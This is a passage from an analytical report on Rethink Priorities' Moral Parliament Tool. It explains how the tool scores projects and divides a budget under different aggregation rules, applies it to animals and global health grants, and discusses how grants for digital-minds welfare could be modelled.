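Bargaining also makes it hard to value research on moral questions. Plant's paper for the Happier Lives Institute lists among its open problems whether internal bargaining can account for the value of moral information. Each delegate acts as if her theory were certainly true, so neither the humans-only delegate nor the one who cares about digital minds sees any point in studying whether sentience is what matters morally. The donor is uncertain, but no delegate represents her uncertainty. Delegates have more reason to fund factual research, since one who believes that any sentient being counts will want to find out which machines are sentient. But some of the work that donors to AI welfare can fund is philosophical, and a parliament of convinced delegates would probably give it too little money.

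## The Rethink Priorities Moral Parliament Tool

Newberry and Ord gave the delegates in Kira's parliament no numerical preferences and no exact procedure for reaching a deal, so they had to guess what the parliament would order for dinner. The Moral Parliament Tool from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how donors can do the most good, supplies both. It is a website where a user picks some charitable projects, fills a parliament with delegates for the worldviews she takes seriously, and chooses an aggregation method. The tool then calculates how to divide her budget among the projects. Shiller (2024), who developed it with Arvo Muñoz Morán, announced it in *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool*, a post of 17 July on the Effective Altruism Forum.

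The tool first works out how highly each project scores on each worldview, then applies the aggregation method to the scores.

### Scoring a project

Rethink Priorities describes each worldview by a set of weights under five components:

- **Beneficiaries:** how much humans, mammals and birds, fish, and invertebrates count.
- **Population:** how much it matters whether an individual is alive now, will exist soon, or will exist in the further future.
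- **Effect type:** how much creating good things matters compared with preventing bad ones.
- **Value type:** how much pleasure and pain, flourishing, and justice and equity contribute to the value of an outcome.
- **Risk:** how far to avoid bad outcomes, or to accept long odds for the sake of very good ones.

A weight of 1 means full importance and a weight of 0 means none. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so a worldview can give full weight to every kind of animal or no weight to any.

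The Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, because Kantian ethics is about respecting the rights of rational creatures. It values only justice and equity, puts far more weight on averting harm than on doing good, and is highly averse to risk. Hedonistic consequentialism counts only pleasure and pain, so it weights each kind of animal by its ability to feel them. Its default weights come from Rethink Priorities' earlier Moral Weight Project. Welfarist consequentialism also values flourishing, and it gives animals much lower weights because Rethink Priorities presumes they can't flourish in the relevant sense.

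The launch version has 19 projects, all hypothetical. Some resemble real charities, but Rethink Priorities designed them to bring out disagreements between worldviews. It describes each project using the same components as the worldviews, recording what share of the benefits falls into each category. For example, 90% of a project's benefits might go to humans and 10% to mammals and birds. Each project also has a scale, the value it would probably create if it succeeded, as judged by someone who cared fully about everything it did.

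The tool then combines the two sets of numbers. For each component apart from risk, it multiplies every weight by the matching share and adds up the results. This gives a match between 0 and 1, roughly the fraction of the project's benefits that count on that worldview. It multiplies the matches together, and multiplies the result by the scale, adjusted for risk:

score = scale × risk adjustment × match on beneficiaries × match on population × match on effect type × match on value type

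*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes a later version of the tool and gives every weight for six worldviews and 15 health projects, so readers can try this on a full set of numbers. It replaces the five components with six suited to healthcare. All the projects have the same scale, so only the matches affect the ranking. Two projects against Covid-19 score as follows under the libertarian worldview.

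| Component | Libertarian weights | Vaccine outreach: shares | Match | Mask mandates: shares | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off 1%, next 9%, next 40%, top 50% | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 |
| Present, future people | 1, 0.25 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Incremental, systemic change | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Children, adults, elderly | 0.18, 1, 0.18 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.672 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.508 |
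| Saving, improving lives | 0.7, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.79 |
| Autonomy, general well-being | 1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.2, 1.2 | 0.04 |
| **Product of the matches** | | | **0.206** | | **0.016** |

The age match for vaccine outreach, for example, is 0.18 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.672. Mask mandates reduce autonomy, so their share for autonomy is negative. Vaccine outreach scores about 13 times as high as mask mandates.

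Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the components as "additive contributors" to a project's score, which suggests adding the matches instead of multiplying them, but their results don't fit that description. They report that the libertarian strongly disfavours mask mandates. Adding the matches puts mask mandates second among the five Covid-19 projects for the libertarian, with 4.34 against 4.88 for vaccine outreach, while multiplying them puts mask mandates last.

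Multiplying also makes more sense than adding, because a shrimp project should score nothing on a worldview that gives invertebrates no weight, however well it does on the other components. If the tool added the matches, the project would still earn points for helping shrimp that are alive now.

The tool can miscalculate the value of a project that has two different effects. Suppose half of a project's benefits go to people alive today and half to chickens that have not hatched yet. On a worldview that counts only people alive today, half the benefits matter, but the tool would multiply 0.5 for beneficiaries by 0.5 for population and get 0.25. Users can avoid the error by entering the two effects separately.

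To account for risk, the tool gives each project a probability of achieving nothing, succeeding, doing far better than expected, or backfiring, and different worldviews put different weights on these outcomes. For example, a project might have a scale of 1,000, an 80% chance of achieving nothing, a 15% chance of success, and a 5% chance of doing as much harm as success would do good. Its expected value is 150 − 50 = 100. Under a cautious worldview that gives harms triple weight, its value is 150 − 150 = 0. Clatterbuck and colleagues left the risk component out of the healthcare version because few of their projects could fail badly. They also redefined scale as a project's overall expected value, so scale figures mean different things in the two versions.

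### Turning scores into a budget

By default, the tool models the good a project does as growing with the square root of its funding, so four times the money does twice the good. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a supplement to the launch post, defends this as a reasonable approximation of diminishing returns to grants and as mathematically convenient. If the good a project does equals its score times the square root of its funding, the best budget under a single worldview gives each project a share proportional to the square of its score.

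Rethink Priorities' live tool scores nine projects on Total Welfarist Consequentialism, the version of the welfarist view that counts present and future individuals equally. The shares in the table were calculated from those scores for this report.

| Project | Score | Best share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers for Chickens | 137.42 | 48.5% |
| Pandemics No More | 113.46 | 33.1% |
| Happier Animals Now | 56.31 | 8.2% |
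| Tuberculosis Initiative | 53.81 | 7.4% |
| AirScrubbers International | 29.37 | 2.2% |
| Direct Transfers Everywhere | 14.48 | 0.5% |
| People for the Just Treatment of Humans | 1.65 | less than 0.1% |
| Artists without Borders | 0.00 | 0% |
| Svalbard Global Book Vault | 0.00 | 0% |

Squaring exaggerates the differences between scores, so the tuberculosis project gets less than a sixth as much money as the chicken campaign despite scoring about two fifths as much. Users can change how steeply returns diminish, or switch the setting off, in which case the chicken campaign would get all the money.

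The tool offers eight aggregation methods. A small hypothetical parliament helps show how they differ. In it, 60 delegates represent a worldview on which only humans count, and 40 represent one on which only animals count. On the humans-only view, the tuberculosis project scores 1 and the chicken campaign scores 0. On the animals-only view, the tuberculosis project scores 0 and the chicken campaign scores 4.

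**My Favourite Theory** adopts the best budget of the worldview with the most delegates. Here that budget gives 100% of the money to tuberculosis, but the best budget of a worldview with several good projects would split the money among them. The rule gives no result when every worldview has the same number of delegates. It can also follow a minority view. In an example from Rethink Priorities, a worldview with credence 0.4 overrules two others that agree with each other and have credence 0.3 each.

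**Maximise expected choiceworthiness** picks the budget with the highest average score, weighted by each worldview's share of delegates. Tuberculosis averages 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the chicken campaign 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The budget is split in proportion to the squares of these averages, 0.36 and 2.56, so the chicken campaign gets 88%.

**Maximin** picks the budget whose lowest score on any worldview is highest. If tuberculosis gets a fraction x of the money, the two scores are √x and 4√(1 − x). The lower one is highest when they are equal, at x = 16/17, so tuberculosis gets 94%. The number of delegates doesn't matter, so the split would be the same if the humans-only view had a single seat. The rule favours whichever worldview is hardest to satisfy, which is almost the reverse of MEC. Like MEC, it needs scores on a common scale and is open to fanaticism. Rethink Priorities imagines someone with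 a tiny credence that cutting down a tree is as wrong as killing many people. Under maximin, that credence could rule out cutting down any tree.

**Approval voting** lets delegates support as many budgets as they like. The tool considers every way of dividing the whole budget in small steps, and each delegate approves any division that scores at least 80% of the highest score possible under her worldview. The division with the most approvals wins.

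If a worldview's favourite projects receive a fraction f of the money, in its preferred proportions, they achieve √f of the maximum. Since √0.64 = 0.8, a delegate with an 80% threshold approves a budget once 64% of it goes where she would have put it. Two worldviews that value none of the same projects can't both get 64%, so no budget wins the approval of both. In the illustrative parliament, any budget with at least 64% for tuberculosis receives 60 votes, and the tool's tie-breaking setting determines which of these budgets wins. With a 70% threshold, each side would need only 49%, and an even split would win all 100 votes.

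Rethink Priorities finds that approval voting usually favours spreading the money, which makes sense when worldviews overlap and a delegate gets some value from what others fund. Approval voting also resists fanaticism, because the strength of a delegate's preference doesn't count once an option meets the approval threshold. However, it tends to favour bland options. If half the delegates find one option merely acceptable and 45% think another is by far the best, the acceptable one wins.

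**Ranked choice voting** and **Borda voting** work on single projects, so the winner takes the whole budget. In ranked choice voting, delegates rank the projects. The tool repeatedly eliminates the project with the fewest first-place votes and passes those votes to the next choice on each ballot, until one project has a majority. If everyone ranks a project second, the tool eliminates it in the first round. In Borda voting, a project's score under a worldview is the number of projects ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and the tool averages these scores, weighting each worldview by its number of delegates. Rethink Priorities restricted Borda voting to single projects because comparing every possible budget with every other would take too much computation.

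Ranked choice voting and Borda can pick different winners. Suppose 60 delegates rank tuberculosis first, chickens second and the Cassandra Fund, a project on catastrophic risks, third. The other 40 rank chickens first, the Cassandra Fund second and tuberculosis third. Tuberculosis wins under ranked choice voting with 60 first places. Under Borda, chickens win with a score of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while tuberculosis scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. If the Cassandra Fund is left off the ballot, tuberculosis wins under Borda too, by 0.2 to −0.2. Including the Cassandra Fund therefore changes the Borda winner even though every delegate prefers chickens to it, much as the rat research did for Abdullah.

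**Moral marketplace** is Kaczmarek and colleagues' scheme without the contracts, so tuberculosis gets 60% and chickens 40%.

**Nash bargaining** uses the marketplace result as the disagreement point and looks for a deal that improves on it. Rethink Priorities says bargains occur "somewhat rarely". Suppose two worldviews control $100 each and have different favourites but share a second choice, and money has constant returns. Both gain from pooling the $200 on the second choice only if each values it more than half as much as its favourite. Worldviews that care about quite different beings seldom share such a second choice. Every party also has to gain, so one delegate who doesn't benefit can block a deal. The tool also can't represent deals that unfold over time, such as a loan from one worldview to another.

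Rethink Priorities chose this disagreement point because it suits a group whose members can spend their own money and because it makes a clearer contrast with the other rules. The first reason is weaker for a single donor, whose worldviews have no money of their own, and the second is about presentation. Rethink Priorities also says that bargaining brings back the problem of comparing scores across theories, because the formula multiplies gains. That seems to be a mistake, since rescaling one worldview's scores doesn't change which deal has the highest product.

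### The effective altruism parliament

To see how much the choice of rule matters, Rethink Priorities built a parliament to represent effective altruists, using a 2019 survey that asked people which moral view they identified with most. About 67% chose utilitarianism, 12% another form of consequentialism, 8% virtue ethics, 3.5% deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and 9.5% something else. Of the utilitarians, 25% leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which aims to reduce suffering but gives no value to pleasure, and 58% towards classical utilitarianism, which counts both pleasure and suffering.

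The parliament follows these figures loosely. Two thirds of the delegates are utilitarians of some kind, and a quarter of those are negative utilitarians. The largest parties are total utilitarianism and the welfarist view in the table of scores, which both count future individuals as much as present ones. Smaller parties represent consequentialists who focus on the near term, on people who already exist, or on avoiding risk. The remaining third of the delegates hold worldviews further from utilitarianism. Many of them are assigned to Egalitarianism, which Rethink Priorities intended to represent effective altruists who mainly care about how we treat animals.

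The survey supports only part of this. It recorded one view per person, so it doesn't measure how uncertain individuals are. It also doesn't show how many utilitarians are averse to risk, or how many people would accept the tool's egalitarian weights. Rethink Priorities had to judge these itself, and its judgements affect the results of some rules. If it had divided the utilitarians into more and smaller groups, My Favourite Theory might have followed Egalitarianism instead.

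The parliament then compared nine projects, three from each of three causes:

- Global health and development: tuberculosis, direct cash transfers, and a campaign for the just treatment of humans.
- Animal welfare: Lawyers for Chickens, shrimp welfare, and Happier Animals Now.
- Global catastrophic risks: the Cassandra Fund, a pandemic project, and an AI project.

| Rule | What it recommended |
|---|---|
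| My Favourite Theory | Strongly favoured catastrophic risks |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp and AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Everything to shrimp |
| Approval voting | Something for every cause, though surprisingly little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread, and nearly the same for both |

Rethink Priorities gave no results for maximin or Borda voting. It assumed diminishing returns in these comparisons but reported the same general pattern without that assumption.

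MEC funded shrimp and AI because each has enormous stakes on some worldviews. Shrimp also won the ranked choice vote, apparently because many delegates ranked it near the top. My Favourite Theory favoured catastrophic risks because the totalist parties don't penalise projects whose benefits lie mostly in the future. But that verdict depends on which projects are available. On the live tool's page for the welfarist view, the chicken campaign beats the pandemic project. If the settings were the same, the lead for catastrophic risks must have come from one of the other two projects in that group, or from total utilitarianism being the larger party.

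The marketplace and Nash bargaining results agreed because the delegates found few deals to make. This is expected when the disagreement point already gives every worldview a share of the budget to spend on its favourite projects.

A donor using this parliament to decide where to give would first have to choose how to aggregate the views, and depending on the method, the result would range from giving everything to shrimp to giving a little to everything. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this and concludes that moral uncertainty leads to further uncertainty about which method to use. It also notes that a method can be judged by how well it suits the decision-maker. A marketplace is a fairly literal model of a community whose members control their own money, but it is a slightly odd model of an individual, who would be allocating some of her savings according to views she barely believes. An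 effective altruist who thinks the survey parliament models the community well therefore has no particular reason to allocate her own donations the same way.

### Multiplying one project's scale by ten

The other test in the launch post keeps the same delegates and changes an assumption about one project. The Cassandra Fund raises public awareness of existential threats, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, hoping to get safety laws passed. Its scale depends on how long the future would last if the threat were averted, how good people's lives would be, and how much credit the fund deserves. Reasonable people could differ over these by far more than a factor of ten.

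The fund's default scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of the shrimp project, but the fund does not rank first under any worldview and ranks sixth under total utilitarianism. When Rethink Priorities tested the fund and a subset of the other projects in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for each worldview, the fund did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting.

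Rethink Priorities then multiplied the scale by ten. Many more worldviews now strongly favoured the fund, as did MEC and Nash bargaining, but approval voting did not.

The square-root setting helps explain why the effect is abrupt. For example, if the fund scores 1 on some worldview and its only rival scores 3, the best budget gives the fund 10%. Multiplying the fund's scale by ten makes the scores 10 and 3, and its share rises to 100/109, or 92%. Under MEC, the budget responds in the same way to the fund's average score across worldviews. Under Nash bargaining, each worldview on which the fund has overtaken its rivals shifts its own share of the budget to the fund.

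A larger future doesn't raise the Cassandra Fund's score under some worldviews. Person-affecting consequentialism, for example, as the tool defines it, counts only individuals who exist now. Delegates for such views would still reject a budget that gave most of the money to the fund, which is probably why the approval voting result hardly changed. The result under My Favourite Theory would change only if the scores changed under the largest party's worldview.

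One might conclude that facts about scale matter so much that moral uncertainty hardly counts, and Rethink Priorities rejects that as too hasty. But it does conclude that, for the kinds of worldview popular among effective altruists, empirical uncertainty matters at least as much as moral uncertainty. If the Cassandra Fund has no downsides and a 10% chance of success, about half the worldviews rank it first even at a fairly modest scale. By raising the scale far enough, Rethink Priorities could even make Artists without Borders the top project on almost every worldview, with negative utilitarianism the exception. (Its score of 0.00 on the welfarist view is therefore presumably a small number rounded down, since no scale can rescue a true zero.)

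This is the launch post's most useful finding for donors choosing between causes. The scale of a project to protect future beings is usually a guess, and under MEC or bargaining a tenfold error in that guess can move most of the budget. Approval voting is less sensitive to such errors, but also to real differences in scale. If the future really is ten times as valuable as the default assumes, a donor who uses approval voting will still divide the budget in almost the same way.

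### Default values and deontology

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it chose the default scales so that the ranking of projects on each worldview would look intuitively right. This is reasonable for a teaching tool, but it limits what the defaults can show. If the chicken campaign beats the tuberculosis project on some worldview, this may be because Rethink Priorities expected it to. Because the rankings are inputs, the tool's only results are what the aggregation methods do with them. A donor who wants evidence about which project is better has to replace the default scales with her own estimates.

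The team also spent many hours discussing the weights and found it difficult to agree, although the stakes were low and the tool was mainly for teaching. Many worldviews and projects could plausibly have been given quite different numbers. "Egalitarianism" and "common sense" each cover a family of views, but the tool has to represent each with a single set of numbers.

Deontology is a deeper problem for the tool. A deontologist typically asks whether an action is permissible, not how much value it creates, and may hold that some actions are wrong whatever the benefits. The tool gives every worldview a score that money can raise without limit. The Kantian delegate therefore behaves like a consequentialist with unusual values, and would accept some violation of rights for a large enough increase in justice. Rethink Priorities concedes that deontologists might have different kinds of preferences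 and might behave differently in a parliament. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that absolute prohibitions "shouldn't be modeled as simple utility subtractions", but think that work on deontological decision theory could help.

Most grants for bed nets or cage-free campaigns don't violate anyone's rights, so the Kantian delegate's scores may be a fair approximation. They are less accurate for anything a deontologist would want to forbid outright, such as migraine research on rats if animals have rights, or creating digital minds to do unpaid work.

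### Where digital minds would fit

The tool has no beneficiary category for digital minds. The launch description lists only four categories: humans, mammals and birds, fish, and invertebrates. The launch post and the live page for the welfarist view together name 12 of the 19 projects, and none is about digital minds. The AI project is in the group on global catastrophic risks, so it presumably protects people from AI systems rather than protecting the systems. Any other project would still have to divide its benefits among the same four categories.

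Users of the website can change the numbers for a project or worldview, but they can't add a new kind of beneficiary. To enter a digital-minds grant, they would have to assign its benefits to an existing category, such as invertebrates. Rethink Priorities has since let users change the categories by editing a spreadsheet. *Customizable Moral Parliament tools for better decision-making* introduced four ready-made parliaments built this way, and Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* applies the method to projects that help effective altruism grow.

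A user who added digital minds would have to weight them under every worldview in her parliament, and she could not always rely on the existing weights for animals. A hedonistic consequentialist would ask whether the system can feel pleasure or pain. The tool's Kantian cares about rational creatures, so she might give full weight to a machine that reasons but feels nothing, and none to a pig. A welfarist would ask whether a digital system can flourish, and the presumption that animals can't would not settle the question for one that can hold a conversation.

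She would also have to decide where to record her doubt about whether digital minds matter at all, and this could change the budget a great deal. Suppose she has a credence of 0.1 that they do. A poverty project scores 1 on every worldview, and a digital-minds project would score 20 if digital minds counted fully. These numbers are illustrative. She could enter her doubt in at least two ways:

- She gives digital minds a weight of 0.1 on every worldview. The digital-minds project then scores 2 everywhere. Under the moral marketplace, every delegate puts 80% of her slice into it, so it gets 80% of the budget.
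- She gives digital minds a weight of 1 for ten delegates out of 100, and a weight of 0 for the rest. The ten put almost all of their money into the project and the others put in nothing, so it gets about 10% of the budget.

Under MEC, the project gets 80% either way, because the average score is 2 in both cases.

Third, a user can treat the doubt as a risk that the project achieves nothing, by entering a 90% chance of futility in its risk settings. On a risk-neutral worldview, this is the same as a weight of 0.1. On a worldview averse to wasting money, the project would score lower, although the user's beliefs are the same.

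The tool's design suggests how to choose, since Rethink Priorities puts moral commitments into worldviews and beliefs about the world into projects. On that division, a user would enter doubt about whether a system feels anything in the project, and doubt about whether feeling is what matters in the delegates. But the tool doesn't keep to this division, because the hedonist's weights for fish and invertebrates already reflect judgements about what those animals can feel. A donor who can't tell which kind of doubt she has, like the woman wondering whether chickens are persons, could reasonably enter it either way. Under the marketplace, AI welfare would get 80% or 10% of her money, depending on which she chose.

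## Parliaments applied to animals and global health

Adding digital minds to the Moral Parliament Tool requires deciding whether to represent doubts about their sentience in the projects or in the delegates. Rethink Priorities faced the same decision when it adapted the tool to farmed animals, since nobody is sure that shrimp or insects feel anything. None of its published parliaments appears to include digital minds, so the animal version is the nearest precedent. In that version, a philanthropic organisation divides its money among farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects, and chooses particular charities later.

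### Chickens, fish, shrimp and insects

Rethink Priorities estimated how many animals leading charities help per $1 million. It weighted each animal by its welfare range, which is the gap between the best and worst experiences the animal can have, as a fraction of the same gap in a human. It used two sets of ranges, its own mean estimates and a far lower set based only on neurophysiological evidence such as neuron counts.

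| Group | Animals helped per $1 million | Welfare range, Rethink Priorities' mean | Welfare range, neurophysiology only | Probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 million | 0.46 | 0.037 | 0.88 |
| Fish | 5 million | 0.34 | 0.00084 | 0.45 |
| Shrimp | 1.5 billion | 0.2 | 0.00088 | 0.43 |
| Insects | 1 billion | 0.2 | 0.00057 | 0.29 |

The last column comes from Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. The parliament uses mean estimates that Rethink Priorities' researchers published in 2024, which may differ slightly from those in the column.

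These probabilities are less certain than two decimal places suggest. Duffy started from three researchers' earlier guesses and adjusted them according to which relevant traits each species seems to have. Duffy compared each animal's tally of traits with a tally for unconscious processes in humans, because a behaviour that people can perform without awareness is weak evidence of feeling. If the tallies match, the guess doesn't change. An exponent of ¼, which Duffy calls "somewhat arbitrary", makes the adjustment smaller. The three researchers had not assessed carp, so Duffy started from their guess for crabs, 0.43, and the evidence raised it only to 0.45. The shrimp figure is the crab guess without any adjustment.

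Rethink Priorities treated doubt about sentience as part of each project's chance of failure, so a grant for animals that feel nothing counts as helping none. Each grant can help no animals, the estimated number, or ten times that number. Suppose insects have a 35% chance of being sentient and, if they are, a grant to help them has a 50% chance of failing, a 40% chance of going to plan and a 10% chance of a tenfold success. (The last three figures are illustrative.) The grant then has an 82.5% chance of helping no animals, a 14% chance of going to plan and a 3.5% chance of the tenfold success. The expected number of animals helped is 0.14 × 1 + 0.035 × 10 = 0.49 times the estimate, and most of that comes from the tenfold success. This method may count the upside twice, since the estimate is already roughly a mean wherever the published figures varied widely.

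Each worldview combines one set of welfare ranges with a level of risk aversion, from none to strong. Worldviews that use Rethink Priorities' ranges rank shrimp and insects far ahead, even with strong risk aversion. Those that use the neurophysiological ranges rank chickens far ahead at every level of risk aversion. A rough calculation from the table of inputs gives the same pattern. It multiplies the number of animals by their welfare range and probability of sentience, and ignores every other risk.

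| Group | Score in millions, Rethink Priorities' ranges | Score in millions, neurophysiology only |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 20.2 | 1.63 |
| Fish | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| Shrimp | 129 | 0.57 |
| Insects | 58 | 0.17 |

A shrimp grant reaches 30 times as many animals as a chicken grant. If a shrimp counts for a little under half a chicken, the shrimp grant has much higher expected value, but if it counts for about a fortieth of a chicken and is also less likely to be sentient, the chicken grant is better. Rethink Priorities' *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* argues more generally that a fairly low chance of sentience does not rule out small invertebrates, because there are so many of them and the chance is well above zero.

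With equal numbers of delegates for each worldview, Rethink Priorities got these results:

| Rule | Allocation |
|---|---|
| Moral marketplace | Spread across the groups |
| Nash bargaining | Spread, but the share for fish goes to the other three groups |
| Approval voting | Similar to bargaining |
| Maximin | Everything to chickens |
| Borda and ranked choice voting | Everything to shrimp |

Fish score lower than chickens in every column of the input table, so no worldview ranks fish above chickens, and a bargain that moves money from fish to other causes can be acceptable under all of them.

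Maximin favours chickens because the neurophysiological worldviews give every group a lower score, which makes them the hardest to satisfy.

Shrimp win the Borda vote because they are the first choice of half the delegates and the second choice of the other half. On the rough scores, shrimp rank above three groups for the first half, and above two and below one for the second. Those net scores of 3 and 1 average 2, while chickens average 1. Ranked choice voting should be closer, since shrimp and chickens would each start with half the first-place votes and the other two groups would have none to transfer. Shrimp presumably won there because of the tie-breaking setting or a small imbalance between the two halves.

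Rethink Priorities gave no result for MEC. With the rough scores and the tool's square-root returns, MEC allocates 81% of the money to shrimp, whereas the marketplace allocates 46% to shrimp, 45% to chickens and 9% to insects. Fish get almost nothing under either method. Rethink Priorities' own settings evidently spread the money more widely, because they gave fish a share that could be traded away.

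This gap between 81% and 46% matters for digital minds. How much a shrimp can feel is at least partly a question about shrimp, but the parliament treats the two sets of welfare ranges as rival worldviews. An organisation that took it as a factual question would average the two sets and give every delegate the result. Under the marketplace, shrimp would then get 81%, the same as under MEC. The animal parliament therefore settles where to put doubt about whether an animal feels, but leaves open where to put doubt about how much it feels. Rethink Priorities says it made contentious assumptions and offers the parliament as a proof of concept. Its *Welfare Range Estimates* describes the ranges as "placeholders", though the best available.

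### Counting animals in global health grants

Some grants meant for people also affect animals. GiveWell leaves those effects out of its cost-effectiveness estimates, and Rethink Priorities built another parliament to see what happens when the estimates include them.

GiveWell measures the value of outcomes in units, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Preventing the death of a child aged five to nine is worth 134 units, and preventing the death of someone over 80 is worth 12. Averting a DALY (disability-adjusted life year, roughly a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death) is worth 2.3. The values for deaths are a weighted average of donors' responses (60%), years of life lost (30%) and a staff member's weights from 2018 (10%).

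One worldview in the parliament uses GiveWell's weights, and the other four are variants of it. The first variant values deaths only by the years of life lost, the second multiplies the value of income by ten, the third multiplies the value of DALYs by five, and the fourth weights farmed animals according to their welfare ranges. The delegates consider $5 million grants to four projects: malaria drugs for children, club foot correction by the charity MiracleFeet, contraception, and Heifer International, which gives farm animals and training to poor families. GiveWell does not recommend Heifer, so the figures for Heifer come from an outside evaluation.

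| Worldview | MiracleFeet | Malaria drugs | Heifer | Contraception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights | 1299 | 1106 | 826 | 454 |
| Years of life lost | 1299 | 1387 | 826 | 473 |
| Income × 10 | 3633 | 3050 | 8183 | 1086 |
| DALYs × 5 | 5455 | 1106 | 826 | 1590 |
| Farmed animals count | 1169 | 998 | 366 | 419 |

Heifer ranks first by a wide margin if income matters ten times as much, and last if the animals it gives out count. The other three projects also lose 8% to 10% in the bottom row. Because these declines are so similar, they look more like the result of rescaling the weights than an effect on animals.

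When every delegate holds GiveWell's weights, MEC gives Heifer about 18% of the budget. When Rethink Priorities made half the delegates animal-focused, Heifer's share fell under MEC and the marketplace, and fell further under maximin. Applying the square rule to the published scores reproduces the 18% and gives Heifer about 11% under both MEC and the marketplace and about 5% under maximin. Heifer's share is lowest under maximin because the animal-focused worldview gives every project its lowest score, so maximin allocates the whole budget according to that worldview.

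Averaging the weights beforehand can also hide disagreement. GiveWell commissioned a survey of people similar to those its charities serve, and some respondents always chose saving lives over any sum of money. Their answers would hardly affect a median, but under MEC or maximin they might influence the budget a great deal. GiveWell doubts the answers, partly because the questions were so hard.

Giving weight to digital minds could change the scores of human-focused grants in the same way. For example, a health charity that installed an AI system to advise nurses would need to be reassessed, though nobody yet knows whether its score should go up or down.

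### Dividing $100 million between animals and people

A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum was about whether an extra $100 million would do more good in animal welfare or in global health. Rethink Priorities applied three of its tools to the question and declined to say which was better. The answer depends on inputs that it thinks everyone should be very unsure about, and the tools often recommend funding both.

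In Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness model, the best animal projects have a much higher expected value than the leading health projects, with somewhat more uncertainty. The model's default estimate is that a campaign to get hens out of cages averts about 700 DALYs per $1,000. A reader who tried to reproduce this figure found that the website labeled an input as a quantity per dollar when it was per $1,000. Rethink Priorities confirmed the mistake, which did not affect the result. After a long exchange, the reader's own estimates ranged from about 1,200 to 2,100 DALYs per $1,000, so two careful calculations from overlapping data can differ by a factor of three even for a well-studied intervention.

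The Portfolio Builder, which divides a budget among causes, starts from an estimate of the good done by the first $1,000 spent on each. Rethink Priorities put this at 25 DALYs for bed nets and between 70 and 1,000 for cage-free campaigns, depending on the moral weight given to chickens. With these estimates, the tool allocates most or all of the money to animals. It does so with high or low moral weights, with moderate risk aversion, and even if the animal projects have a 25% chance of success and the health projects 99%.

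The result reverses if returns diminish very slowly in global health and slowly in animal welfare. Nearly the whole $100 million then goes to health, though with $1 million, 77% would still go to animals. To illustrate, suppose the first $1,000 does 40 times as much good for animals as for people, health grants have constant returns, and the good done by the nth $1,000 for animals falls in proportion to n^−0.4. Money then does more good for animals until n^0.4 reaches 40, at about $10 million, and the remaining $90 million should go to people. If the first $1,000 does only 2.8 times as much good for animals, which is the ratio of 70 to 25, animals should get about $13,000.

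Moral weights and diminishing returns therefore can't be considered separately at this scale, and Rethink Priorities thinks returns may be the most important factor. Funders also disagree about the starting ratio. Emily, who introduced herself on a forum as leading global health and wellbeing grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that the foundation did not use Rethink Priorities' weights and that its own were lower. She put the gap between its marginal animal and human grants within one order of magnitude, while a critic had put it at three orders of magnitude.

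Rethink Priorities used the original parliament for the moral side of the question. Utilitarian delegates prefer the best animal projects, welfarist consequentialists rate the best animal and health projects about equally, and most of the others lean towards health. Delegates who care mainly about individuals alive today also lean towards health, because most animal campaigns benefit animals not yet born.

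Replying to a comment, Hayley Clatterbuck, who built the adapted parliaments, tried a second set of delegates. She gave 50% of the seats to total utilitarianism, 37% to the total version of the welfarist view and 12% to common sense, percentages she described as semi-random. She also switched off diminishing returns.

| Rule | All worldviews equally represented | Mostly utilitarian and welfarist |
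|---|---|---|
| MEC | Nearly everything to shrimp | Everything to animals |
| Approval voting | Mainly global health | Money for both |
| Moral marketplace | Wide spread | Not reported |
| Nash bargaining | Not reported | Money for both |
| Maximin | Not reported | Everything to global health |

Approval voting helps global health because every worldview in the tool gives weight to relieving human suffering, while only some give weight to shrimp. MEC favours shrimp for the same reason as in the effective altruism parliament. With the mostly utilitarian parliament, a donor could send the entire $100 million to either cause by switching between MEC and maximin, without changing any beliefs. The marketplace's allocation is steadier. When Rethink Priorities raised the utilitarians to half of the seats in the broader parliament, the allocation moved towards animals, but not by much.

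The commenter had argued that anyone who gives utilitarianism so little weight that health beats animal welfare could equally well justify helping people in rich countries. Clatterbuck answered that many worldviews that favour global health also favour helping the worst off. The commenter replied that a caged hen, whose life is probably worse than no life at all, seems worse off than a person whose life is worth saving. That seems right, so the principle of helping the worst off favours people over hens only if one has already decided that hens count for little.

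### What carries over to digital minds

The same arithmetic extends easily to digital minds, which could be a fifth group in the animal parliament with their own number of beneficiaries, welfare range and probability of sentience. If a $1 million grant reached 10 billion systems, each with a welfare range of 0.2 and a 1% chance of being sentient, it would score 20 million on the rough scale, about the same as chickens on Rethink Priorities' ranges. These three inputs are made up, and nobody has good estimates to replace them.

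The number of shrimp on farms is hard to estimate, but it depends on ponds, feed and buyers, and charities can work out how many a campaign reaches. The owner of an AI system, however, can change the number of running copies in an afternoon. If a company rented enough computers to run ten times as many copies, a donor who multiplies by headcount would value her AI welfare grant ten times as highly.

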